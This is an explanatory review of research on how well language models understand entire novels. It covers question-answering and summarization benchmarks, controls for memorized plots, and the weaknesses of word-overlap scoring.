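# How well language models understand whole novels, and what that implies for story-arc accounts of long conversations

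## Local facts, whole-story structure and how tests tell them apart

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. Many can now take in a whole novel at once. Researchers like to test them on novels because, as Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues observe in *Attention Flows* (2026), few other texts that people regularly write and read are as long and still coherent throughout. The tests are meant to show whether a model given the whole book follows the story or mainly finds facts in it.

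Kristen Perrin's mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder* illustrates the difference between local facts and whole-story structure. The book states that a character named Emily Sparrow is pregnant, so a reader can learn this from one sentence. Identifying the father requires connecting several parts of the book. The parts set in 1966 leave two candidates, John and Lord Gravesdown. Emily's baby, Laura, is adopted and later has a daughter, Annie. In the latter part of the book, in the present day, John confesses to Annie that he is her grandfather. To conclude that he fathered Emily's baby, a reader has to remember how Annie is descended from Emily. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave the novel to Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model of that year, together with the claim that Emily was pregnant with John's child. The model labeled the claim false, with the explanation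 that the text never explicitly states who the father is.

A question's *evidence scope* is how much of the book a reader needs to answer it. Karpinska and colleagues distinguish between one or two sentences, one continuous passage, and the whole book. A *local fact* is a plot fact that a reader can establish from a sentence or a single passage. *Global reasoning* requires combining evidence from distant parts of the book, as with Emily's child.

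Models read text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. The 67 books in NoCha, a test by Karpinska and colleagues, average 127,324 tokens, or 98,587 words, and about 130,000 tokens is a reasonable estimate for a typical novel. The 150 out-of-copyright novels that Hicke and colleagues collected average 147,173 tokens. A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at one time. Context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to millions within a few years, so most novels now fit easily into the largest ones.

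Story-arc accounts of conversation hold that a model continues a long exchange with a user as it would continue a story, so its behavior follows a narrative course. Some versions require the model to relate the present moment to everything before it, which a model that could only look up local facts could not do.

### What a human reader builds

Psychologists say that a person who understands a story has formed a *situation model*, which Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, define as an integrated mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes, rather than of the text itself. They illustrate it with a 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks. Some listeners heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Afterwards they often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath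 "it", the log. Other listeners heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made this mistake. Replacing "them" with "it" changes one word in both versions, but it preserves the situation only when the turtles are on the log, because a fish beneath them is then also beneath the log.

Readers need more than links between neighboring sentences to build such a model. Zwaan and Radvansky borrow a passage in which a fishmonger named Anders has a cousin in prison and a wife who lost her bathing cap, and the wife's car is double-parked. Every sentence picks up something from the previous one, but together they don't form a story. On their account, readers build a small model of the current sentence and work it into a larger model of everything so far, along five dimensions: time, space, causes, goals and characters. Readers keep a character's goal readily available in memory until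 the character achieves or replaces it, even when other events come in between. This seems the part of the theory most relevant to novels, where a matter raised in an early chapter can stay unresolved for hundreds of pages.

The evidence for the five dimensions is uneven. In 1998 Zwaan and Radvansky saw no strong evidence that readers track spatial layout unless asked to. But a later article, *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, cites experiments in which adult readers noticed contradictions about place, time and characters, and infers that they routinely represent all three.

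Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, distinguish three layers of memory for a text: its exact wording, the meaning of its individual statements, and the situation it describes. They analyze an experiment by Susan Zimny in which people read texts of 150 to 200 words about familiar outings, such as a trip to the movies. The readers then judged whether they had seen certain sentences before, some immediately and others after 40 minutes, two days or four days. The sentences included originals, paraphrases, inferences that the text supported but did not state, and new sentences that merely fitted the context. The gap in recognition between originals and paraphrases measures memory for the wording, the gap between paraphrases and inferences measures memory for what the text stated, and the gap between inferences and new sentences measures memory for the situation. Memory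 for the wording showed up only on the immediate test. Memory for the statements faded but was still there after four days, and memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warn that such results depend on the task and the material. Some of the apparent memory for the situation could also be general knowledge, since readers already know how a trip to the movies goes.

Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, looked at what changes as stories get longer. They used eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses, modeled on spoken accounts of personal experience, with about 200 participants for each. Half of the participants retold the story. The others saw single clauses, some real and some invented but plausible, and judged which had been in it. Because people sometimes accept a clause that they do not remember, the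 researchers corrected for guessing:

M/L = (h − f) / (1 − f)

Here L is the number of clauses in the story, M is the number a reader retains, h is the share of real clauses that readers accept, and f is the share of invented clauses they accept. If h is 80% and f is 20%, readers retained an estimated 75% of the story.

Both retention and recall grew in proportion to the story's length, but for the longest story, participants began to condense several clauses into one sentence of their own. When the researchers scrambled the order of the clauses, people recognized single clauses about as well as before but recalled far fewer. They tended to recall those clauses in the order of the original story, which they had never seen. Recognizing the pieces of a story and retelling it are evidently separate abilities.

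Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, turn the tendency to summarize into a mathematical model. They treat a remembered story as a tree, with the whole story at the top and each point splitting into at most four finer ones. A person retelling the story works down through four levels and produces one clause for each point reached. Both fours come from estimates of human working memory. The fourth level can hold at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 points, so retellings stop growing at about 64 clauses, and each clause has to cover more as stories get longer. The predictions were close to the data for 11 stories of 19 to 194 clauses. Human judges agreed well on which part of the story a concrete sentence covered but could disagree substantially about abstract ones, a difficulty that also arises in tests of summaries.

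None of these experiments used texts close to the length of a novel. If the pattern holds at that length, a person who has just finished a book should remember who wanted what and why the story ended as it did, but have trouble recalling details such as the color of a coat in chapter three. A model with the text in front of it may well be good at such details and poor at the larger story, in which case a test of small details would overstate how well it had understood the book.

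### Why fitting the book in is not enough

A context window limits how much text a model can take in, but doesn't establish what the model can do with that text. The usual check is the *needle test*, in which a model must find a sentence planted in a long, unrelated text. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) describes the two versions that first became popular. Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a pass key among repeated filler sentences about green grass and blue sky. Greg Kamradt planted a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco and asked the model a question about it.

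A model that fails a needle test cannot find the planted sentence, so it cannot reason from it either. Passing the test shows little. Karpinska and colleagues point out that the planted sentence is easier to spot because it is unrelated to the text around it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) adds that the information comes directly after the keyword that leads to it, so the model only has to find the keyword and read on. Hicke and colleagues therefore treat needle tests as a lower bound that establishes that the model has access to its text.

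Asking whether Emily is pregnant is like a needle test, except that the sentence to find belongs to the story. Asking who the father is differs more from a needle test, because there may be no single sentence that gives the answer. Scores reflect this difference. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a published score of 100% on the plain needle test at 128,000 tokens. NoCha tests models on pairs of claims about novels, one true and one false, and a slightly later version of GPT-4 Turbo judged both claims correctly in only 40.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

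### Memorized plots, local questions and lucky answers

Replacing the needle with a real novel creates three new problems that any test based on novels has to deal with.

Training data probably includes many famous novels, along with summaries and reviews of them, so a model can answer questions about these books from *memorized knowledge* without using the text. The amount memorized varies from book to book. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found memorized text from *The Da Vinci Code* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but effectively none from another novel, *Killer Instinct*. That study concerns a book's exact words, and a model could still learn a novel's plot from a review without memorizing any of its text.

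The simplest control is to run the test again without the text. *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents, reports an average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. The lower figure serves the same purpose as the guessing correction in the memory experiments. Hicke and colleagues had nine models summarize novels, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author, and measured how closely the wording matched Wikipedia's plot summaries on a scale from 0 to 100. Summaries written from the text scored about 4.2, and those written from the title and author scored 3.6. Human summaries of different novels, compared with one another, scored 1.2. By this crude measure, having the novel's text made only a modest difference.

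Other researchers use the run without the text to filter questions. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, removed 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the file. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter filter in *SagaScale*. They generated 11,584 questions about 103 novels and dropped any that even one of four strong models could answer without the book. This filter accounted for most of the losses, and after further checks for correctness and relevance, 1,124 questions remained. No model scored above 11.7% on them without the book. Such a strict filter probably also changes what the test measures. Summaries and reviews mostly repeat the main turns of a plot, so questions about those turns are the most likely to be removed, and the remaining questions may lean toward detail.

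Another control is to choose books published too recently for the model to have seen, as Karpinska and colleagues did with novels from 2023 and 2024. This works well, but only for a time, because a book that was new to the models of 2024 may be in the training data of their successors. Changing the names in a famous novel is easier, but it may not stop a model from recognizing the book. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels that another test had disguised this way, the model recognized the originals and identified the changed names.

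A question about a long book may also need only one page of it. Writing questions about the whole story takes a lot of work, because the writer has to read and understand all of it first. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments*, give this as the reason most question-answering tests at the time used short stories or short excerpts. Having a model write the questions does not remove the problem, because, as Du and colleagues note, a model that sees only an isolated piece of a book tends to write simple, local questions. They therefore also gave their model the book's Wikipedia page.

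A question can require evidence from across a book without testing whether a model understands the story. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to read books through search tools, distinguishes book questions from ordinary multi-step questions because their evidence lies across a whole book. But counting how often a character runs away also takes evidence from many chapters, and it doesn't require understanding why he runs. Karpinska and colleagues make this objection to counting questions in an earlier test. To address it, they had readers label a sample of claims as local or global, according to the scope of the evidence, so that they could report scores for each type separately.

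Finally, a model can be right for the wrong reason, and random guessing gets a single true-or-false claim right half the time. Karpinska and colleagues therefore write *paired claims*, one true and one false, about the same event, and give credit only if the model labels both correctly. The share of pairs it gets right is its *pair accuracy*. In one pair, both claims said that a key was found in a wooden chest. The model wrote that the key had not been in the chest when it judged the true claim, but did not dispute that detail when it judged the false one. Scoring the claims separately would have given it credit for one of them.

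A model can label a claim correctly while misunderstanding the story, so some researchers also check its explanation. In John Brownlow's *Assassin Eighteen*, a character called Seventeen admits to Kat, on Sigrid's boat, that he had the same underwater dream as she did. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, correctly labeled this true, but its explanation placed the conversation just after two other characters pulled Kat from the water, a rescue that happens much later in the book. Only someone who knows the novel would notice the error, so the checking is slow. Three of the researchers did it themselves, on seven books they had read.

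## Questions about whole books: NarrativeQA and its successors

NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts, and several later tests reuse its questions or were designed in response to its weaknesses. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues created it because they thought models could pass the reading tests of the time without much understanding (*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, 2017). In most of those tests, people wrote the questions while looking at a short text, and a single sentence of that text usually contained the answer.

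To avoid this, the researchers never showed the stories to the people who wrote the questions. They took books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works, and film scripts from the web, and matched each one with its plot summary on Wikipedia. Paid workers then read a summary and wrote ten questions with answers. Their instructions were to imagine testing students who had read the full story but not the summary, and the website blocked them from copying text. Other workers checked whether each question was answerable from the summary, which was true of all but 2.3%, and wrote a second answer. This produced 46,765 question-answer pairs about 1,567 stories, or about 30 per story. (The paper's own tables add up to 1,572 stories, and *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) also counts 783 books and 789 scripts.)

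A worker who has seen only the summary can't build a question around one sentence of the book. If a line of the summary condenses a whole chapter, answering a question about that line may require reading the whole chapter. But the method doesn't guarantee this, because some lines of a summary just repeat something the book states once. The stories average about 60,000 tokens, less than half the length of a typical novel, and the summaries average about 650.

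### Answering from the summary and from the full text

NarrativeQA has two settings, one in which the model answers from the summary and one in which it answers from the full text alone. Kočiský and colleagues scored answers mainly by how many words and phrases they share with the workers' answers. The table reports one such measure, Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order and runs from 0 to 100.

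| | From the summary | From the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Model given only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span Prediction | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Closest phrase in the text, chosen with the answer known | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| People | 57.0 | not measured |

The Attention Sum Reader and Span Prediction were standard reading models of 2017, and neither could take in a whole book. In the full-text setting, a search program first picked out a few 200-word passages that resembled the question, and the model answered from those, but this barely helped. Kočiský and colleagues also had models rank all the answers written for a story, and the Attention Sum Reader ranked the right one lower, on average, than a model that had seen only the question. Kočiský and colleagues suspect that Span Prediction did so badly because the workers' wording came from the summaries and had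 little in common with the books' wording.

The human score compares one worker's answer with another's, and both workers had read only the summary. Nobody measured how well people answer after reading the book, so the original results can't show how far models were from a human reader of the full text.

### How much of the story a question needs

One sample question is what fatal injury Jacob suffers in the film *Jacob's Ladder*, and the answer is a bayonet wound to the stomach. An attacker bayonets him early in the script, but a doctor declares him dead only at the end, in a field hospital in Vietnam. Kočiský and colleagues present the question as an example of reasoning across a very long stretch of text.

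However, the wording of the question reveals that the injury was fatal, so a model that finds the stabbing can answer without reading the ending. "What happened to Jacob in Vietnam?" would have been much harder. Another sample question, about the year in which the hero of *Armageddon 2419 A.D.* wakes from his long sleep, requires even less of the text, because he gives the year in a single paragraph recounting his own life.

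Based on a small manual check of three film scripts, Kočiský and colleagues say that most of their questions require reading at least several paragraphs, and some require passages from different parts of the story. The mix of questions doesn't suggest that answering them usually requires understanding the whole plot. In a sample of 300, about 31% asked for a person and 10% for a place, while 9% asked for a reason. *BookQA* (2019) kept only the "who" questions about books, such as who is charged with attempted murder, and still had 3,427 of them.

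Better evidence comes from giving a model very little of the book. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) tested PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on the 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set. For each question, the model saw only one passage, chosen by a simple keyword search, which left out over 97% of the text on average. It still scored 43.5% on one of two rating methods and 55.3% on the other. With two passages, it scored 51.7% and 64.5%. Some answers may have come from memory, because the books are old and freely available online. Even so, one well-chosen passage seems to be enough for a large share of NarrativeQA's questions. The remaining questions are not necessarily global, since the search may have picked the wrong passage.

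That second possibility was a serious problem in the years after 2017. *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books* (2020) describes a typical system, which cut each book into 200-word pieces and had a model answer from the pieces that a search returned. A low score for such a system could result from poor search or poor reading, and is weak evidence of what a model does when given the whole story.

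*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, is a broad comparison of models that includes NarrativeQA but uses only the summaries, not the books. A typical summary is about one two-hundredth the length of a novel, so a NarrativeQA score in HELM measures how well a model reads roughly a page of text. Anyone who cites a NarrativeQA score as evidence about novels needs to check whether the model was given the books or the summaries.

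For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers had one model summarize each story and a second model answer NarrativeQA's questions from the summary instead of the full text. The results were competitive with those of systems that searched the story itself. Evidently, questions written from one summary can often be answered from another, even a machine-written one. This suggests that NarrativeQA's questions are mostly about events and characters prominent in the plot. A question about a prominent event can still be answerable from a single passage.

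### What word-overlap scores miss

HELM scores answers with F1, a common measure of shared words. It combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's. This scoring can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Another of NarrativeQA's sample questions, about *Ghostbusters II*, asks how Oscar is related to Dana, and the reference answer is "her son". The answer "Dana is Oscar's mother" is right but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. "Her nephew" is wrong but scores 0.5, since one of its two words matches one of the two in the reference, making P and R both one half.

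The original results already showed signs of this problem. In the table above, a program that was given the right answer and copied the most similar phrase from the summary scored 59.9, slightly higher than people did. People who agree about a story still phrase their answers differently, which lowers their scores.

Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, tried to find out how much of NarrativeQA's difficulty came from the scoring, how much from faulty material and how much from the books. They first checked the 177 books in the test set by hand and removed eight (4.5%) whose questions were unanswerable because the summary belonged to a different work. They also removed 20 plays and 11 non-narrative texts, which were outside the scope of the new test but not faulty, bringing the total removed to 39 books (22%). They then stripped web formatting, license notices and other stray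 text from the remaining 138 books, about 3,000 tokens per book.

They then had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, compare each question and answer with the summary and correct any errors. Some of the errors were obvious. One question about Joseph Conrad's *Youth* was why a new ship was brought in from Liverpool, but in the summary it was a new crew. Another question was about how a character chooses to leave Oxford, and one of its two reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students".

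The model changed 1,608 of the 4,223 questions that remained, or 38%. This overstates how many were faulty, because many changes only reworded questions that human checkers had found acceptable. Two of the researchers checked 176 changed items. When the model had corrected only the question or only the answer, they accepted about 95% of its corrections. When it had changed both, they accepted 65%, so they removed all 308 items of that kind. They also removed 130 duplicates, which left 3,785 questions.

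To compare scoring methods, two of the researchers rated answers by seven models to 500 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then checked whether each automatic score put the seven models in the same order as the human ratings did. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of models:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both methods rank in the same order, and D is the number that they rank in opposite orders. τ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

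Rouge-L and F1 both had a τ of about 0.06, meaning they agreed with people on 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. METEOR, a word-overlap score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, reached 0.44. Language models did best as judges when given the summary along with the reference answers. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading, reached 0.69, or about 84% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 0.56 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.52. Because there were only seven models to rank, the 95% intervals are wide (0.33 to 0.98 for Prometheus 2 and 0.14 to 0.81 for METEOR), and the order among the better methods is uncertain. The evidence against Rouge-L and F1 seems stronger, since both did badly on the original and the corrected questions.

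The choice of score changes which model looks best. When the seven models answered from the full text, NExtLong-8B, a small open model, ranked first by Rouge-L, and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked second to last. But Prometheus 2 gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the highest average, 3.30 out of 5, and NExtLong-8B the lowest, 2.84. Answer length is one likely reason. Bonomo and colleagues found that Rouge-L drops when an answer is much longer or shorter than the reference, and NarrativeQA's reference answers average fewer than five words.

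Correcting the questions had a smaller effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's METEOR score rose from 27.4 on the original books to 28.6 after unsuitable books were removed, and to 29.9 after the questions were corrected. Faulty questions therefore explain only a little of the models' earlier low scores. Even with the corrected questions and a better judge, no model averaged above 3.3 out of 5. However, all of them were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, because having a model read a whole book for every question was costly.

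Bonomo and colleagues say that LiteraryQA is well suited to testing whether a model can combine information from several passages, because its questions were written from summaries. But they did not label which questions need several passages and which need only one, or report separate scores for the two kinds, so LiteraryQA can't show whether models do worse on questions that need several.

### NovelQA: scores by type of question

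*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) does label its questions by scope. It covers 89 English novels that average more than 200,000 tokens, although the shortest have about 67,000. Most of the question writers were students of English literature who worked on novels they already knew well. About half the 2,305 questions follow templates, and the writers made up the rest freely. Each question comes with the evidence that supports its answer.

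*Single-hop* questions, such as what the Colonel smoked in McQueen's compartment in *Murder on the Orient Express*, require evidence from one sentence or a few adjacent ones. *Detail* questions, such as how many candles Madame Magloire lights at a dinner in *Les Misérables*, also require only a sentence or two, but they concern something too minor to affect the rest of the plot. *Multi-hop* questions require evidence from several paragraphs or even several chapters. The first two types are local in the sense used here, and the third is closer to global.

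Models either wrote a short answer or chose from four options. GPT-4 wrote the correct answer to 46.9% of questions and chose the correct option for 71.8%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 53.7% and 71.1%. Human readers who knew the books scored 90% and 97%, but on only 100 questions about five novels. The next table breaks down the written answers of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The row for multi-hop questions without counting is a weighted average of the published scores for each subject.

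| Type of question | Number | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 986 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Detail | 512 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| Multi-hop, all | 807 | 32.8 | 30.3 |
| Multi-hop, counting only | 463 | 21.2 | 17.1 |
| Multi-hop, without counting | 344 | about 49 | about 48 |
| Single-hop, about plot | 414 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| Multi-hop, about plot | 64 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

Both models did about half as well on multi-hop questions as on single-hop ones, a gap of over 30 points, but much of that gap comes from counting questions. More than half of the multi-hop questions ask how many times something happens, for example how often Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*, and the objection that Karpinska and colleagues raised to counting questions applies to them. Without these questions, the gap is 15 to 17 points.

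That remaining gap is fairly weak evidence that local questions were easier for these models. Many of the multi-hop questions that remain are about aliases or lists of places, and don't require following the story. The plot questions are probably the fairest comparison, but only 64 of them are multi-hop, so Claude 2.1's difference of about ten points could be chance. When Claude 2.1 chose from four options, the difference disappeared, with 85.0% on multi-hop plot questions and 83.3% on single-hop ones. Both models also did worse on detail questions than on multi-hop questions that don't involve counting, even though a detail question needs only a sentence or two. A fact's prominence seems to matter at least as much as how widely its evidence is spread.

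Wang and colleagues also looked for hard questions. Before designing the templates, they tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and found that both tended to fail on information spread over several chapters and on details unconnected to the main theme. They then focused the templates on those weaknesses. This is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but the average scores don't measure how well models answer the questions an ordinary reader would ask about a novel.

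Memorized knowledge also complicates the results. Without any of the text, GPT-4 still answered 34.3% of questions correctly in its own words and 60.9% in multiple-choice form. Giving it the novel added only 11 to 13 percentage points. Models probably remember famous plots best, which may also help explain why Claude 2.1 did so well on the multiple-choice plot questions.

### Where in the book the evidence lies

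Wang and colleagues also sorted questions by where in the book the evidence appears. GPT-4 wrote correct answers to 53.6% of questions when the evidence came within the first 100,000 tokens, and to 32.0% when it came later. For Claude 2.1, the figures were 62.0% and 30.6%. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that models struggle with text beyond 100,000 tokens.

A simpler explanation for much of the drop may be that some novels didn't fit in the models' context windows. GPT-4's window was 128,000 tokens, and the researchers cut off the end of any novel that was too long, so GPT-4 didn't receive the evidence for many of the later questions. On those questions, it scored 32.0% for written answers and 59.2% for multiple choice, close to its scores across all questions without any text (34.3% and 60.9%). Claude 2.1 had a window of 200,000 tokens, so fewer novels had to be cut, but the longest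 still did.

The results for novels of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens avoid this problem because those novels fit into every model's context window. GPT-4 and two smaller models did better on them when the evidence was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. This pattern shows how well the models find a passage, but not whether they can connect several. To measure the two abilities separately, a test must vary the number of reasoning steps and the length of the text independently, as the later NovelHopQA does.

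Wang and colleagues had the models answer again and quote the sentences that supported each answer. GPT-4, which was also one of the models being tested, then graded all the quotations from 0 to 100 on whether they were correct, relevant and sufficient. Its own quotations averaged 31.7 and Claude 2.1's averaged 25.0. Some scores were low because the models failed to follow the instructions after such a long input. But the models probably also reached many correct answers from memory or a rough sense of the book, without finding the evidence.

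### SagaScale: the whole novel against selected excerpts

SagaScale, the test by Du and colleagues, handles memorized knowledge better because of the strict filter described earlier. It uses 77 English and 26 Chinese novels, and in January 2026 it was one of the few tests on full novels with results for 2025 models. Du and colleagues compared three ways for a model to answer: with the whole novel, with the three 512-token excerpts that best matched the question, or as an agent that could search up to eight times and receive three excerpts each time. The last two are forms of *retrieval*, in which the model receives selected excerpts instead of the whole text.

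Only a few models had windows large enough for every book. Du and colleagues counted a novel that did not fit as a failure, which makes the whole-novel scores of the other models look much worse than they were. The fairest comparison is therefore among models with windows of a million tokens:

| Model | Three excerpts (%) | Repeated search (%) | Whole novel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
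| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost 80% of questions correctly when given the whole novel, much better than older tests would suggest. Its accuracy held steady as books got longer, while that of the other three models in the table declined. Three of the four models did far better with the whole book than with the best of the search methods, which goes against the idea that a model needs help finding the relevant passage.

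The pattern is less clear among models with smaller context windows. On the novels that fit in its window, Claude Sonnet 4, run without its reasoning mode, scored 53.8% with the whole text and 63.1% with repeated search. But 27% of its whole-novel answers were not in the requested format. Some of its errors may therefore come from failing to follow a simple instruction after a long input, rather than from misunderstanding the story.

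A large share of SagaScale's questions must be local, so the advantage of the whole novel may not be evidence of global reasoning. Given only three excerpts, which total about 1,500 tokens and make up less than 1% of a typical book in the set, every model answered between 43% and 52% of the questions. Memory explains little of this, because the questions had passed the filter for memorized knowledge.

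The way Du and colleagues generated the questions makes this unsurprising. They instructed a model to write questions that need several pieces of information, but allowed the pieces to come from different parts of the same passage. Answers had to be a number, a name or a short phrase. A later filter removed questions that few people seemed likely to ask, judging by the number of web search results. One question that it kept asks how many children Dr. Holmes has in *Mrs. Dalloway*. Another asks what event lets Toad escape after he confesses to an engine driver. The answer is the passage through a tunnel, which belongs to the same episode. (The paper attributes this one to *Oliver Twist*, but Toad is a character in *The Wind in the Willows*. When the researchers checked a random sample of 100 questions, they found 95 fully correct.)

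When no model could answer a question from three excerpts, at least one could answer it by repeated search in 73% of cases. Those questions may have needed several passages, or just one that the first search missed. The same two explanations could account for the further gain from reading the whole novel. Du and colleagues classify their questions by subject, such as characters, places and reasons, but not by evidence scope. SagaScale therefore shows that the best models of 2025 could answer most questions about a long novel they had not memorized, but not how well they handled the global questions.

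Retrieval doesn't always do worse than giving a model the whole text. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) had a model divide each novel into scenes and arrange them under a tree of storylines, from broad themes down to particular events. To answer a question, the model started with 20 matching scenes and could use the tree to retrieve more, for up to ten rounds. On NovelQA, LiteraryQA and a set of questions about detective stories, this worked better for Qwen3 models than giving them as much of the novel as fit in their context window. But the tree also gave the model an outline of the plot, so the result doesn't imply that selected passages alone would have been enough. It may mean that these models benefit from having the story's structure worked out for them first.

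## Summaries of whole books: accuracy, coherence and coverage

Summarizing a book seems closer to following a whole story than answering questions about it, because the model has to work out which events matter and how they connect without a question to guide it. But summaries are harder to grade than answers. A summary can be *faithful*, meaning that each of its claims is true of the book, but omit a major event such as a murder, or it can be coherent but name the wrong murderer. Researchers have therefore measured coherence, accuracy and coverage separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

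### Summarizing a book in pieces

In 2023, GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, so it could summarize a novel only in pieces. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of doing this. In *hierarchical merging*, the model summarizes each piece separately, merges the summaries of neighboring pieces, and keeps merging until one summary remains. In *incremental updating*, the model reads the pieces in order, revising one running summary after each piece and compressing it when it gets too long.

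The weakness of merging is that the model first summarizes the late chapters without access to the early ones. Updating avoids this, but each step is harder because it requires choosing what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the rest.

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 use both methods to summarize 100 books from the previous year, which averaged 190,000 tokens and included some nonfiction. They found no online summaries of these books that a model could have memorized. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without reading the books. They marked anything confusing and wrote a question about it. For example, one summary said that a mysterious man introduces a character called Proctor to "Arrivalism", and the proofreader asked who the man was. The proofreaders marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. When they later checked one another's marks,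 they agreed with about 80% of them.

The researchers sorted the errors into eight types:

| Error | What is wrong | Merging, per 100 sentences | Updating, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without explanation | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
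| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is faulty | 0.7 | 0.8 |

More than half of the errors in both kinds of summary are omissions. Merging led to fewer errors of every type except inconsistency, which was about equally common with both methods. In one inconsistent summary, Proctor marries his brother to a woman who is apparently their mother.

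Because this checking was expensive, the researchers had GPT-4 look for the same eight errors, one sentence at a time. The resulting score, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences without an error:

BooookScore = 100 × (sentences without an error) / (all sentences)

Human checkers agreed with 78% of the errors that GPT-4 reported, about the same rate as for errors marked by the proofreaders. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4's summaries scored 89.1 for coherence when merged and 82.5 when updated. For Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, the scores were 91.1 and 78.6. When Claude 2 read pieces of 88,000 tokens instead, the two methods scored about the same, with 90.3 for merging and 90.9 for updating. A book of average length in this set requires about 93 updates with the small pieces and only three with the large ones, so the loss of coherence seems to come from revising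 and compressing the summary so many times.

The one clear advantage of updating was detail. When the proofreaders compared GPT-4's two summaries of each book, they found the updated one more detailed in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. They preferred the merged summary's structure in 59% of cases and the updated summary's in 35%. Overall, they chose the merged summary only slightly more often, by 54% to 44%, because some of them valued the extra detail more than the coherence.

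Since nobody compared the summaries with the books, a well-organized summary of an invented plot could get a perfect score. Chang and colleagues did look closely at one novel, *A History of Burning*, which follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Every configuration they tried got some facts wrong, and Claude 2 named the wrong woman as one character's mother. Given the book in large pieces, Claude 2 also left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end.

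### Claims checked by people who had read the books

Checking a summary's accuracy requires someone who knows the book, and paying people to read whole novels is expensive. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided most of the cost by recruiting people who had already read a recent book for pleasure. Karpinska and colleagues later found readers for NoCha in the same way. The 14 readers in FABLES covered 26 books averaging about 121,000 tokens. The books were supposed to be fiction from 2023 or 2024, but the list includes *The Wager*, a history, and *Sorrow and Bliss*, which came out in 2020.

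In February 2024, five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split each summary into claims that each made sense on their own. Each reader labeled the claims from all five summaries of a book, could search the book's text, and supported the labels with reasons and quotations. This took about 11 hours per book and produced labels for 3,158 claims. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and gave the same label to 91% of them.

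| Model | Largest piece, in tokens | Faithful (%) | Partly supported (%) | Unfaithful (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

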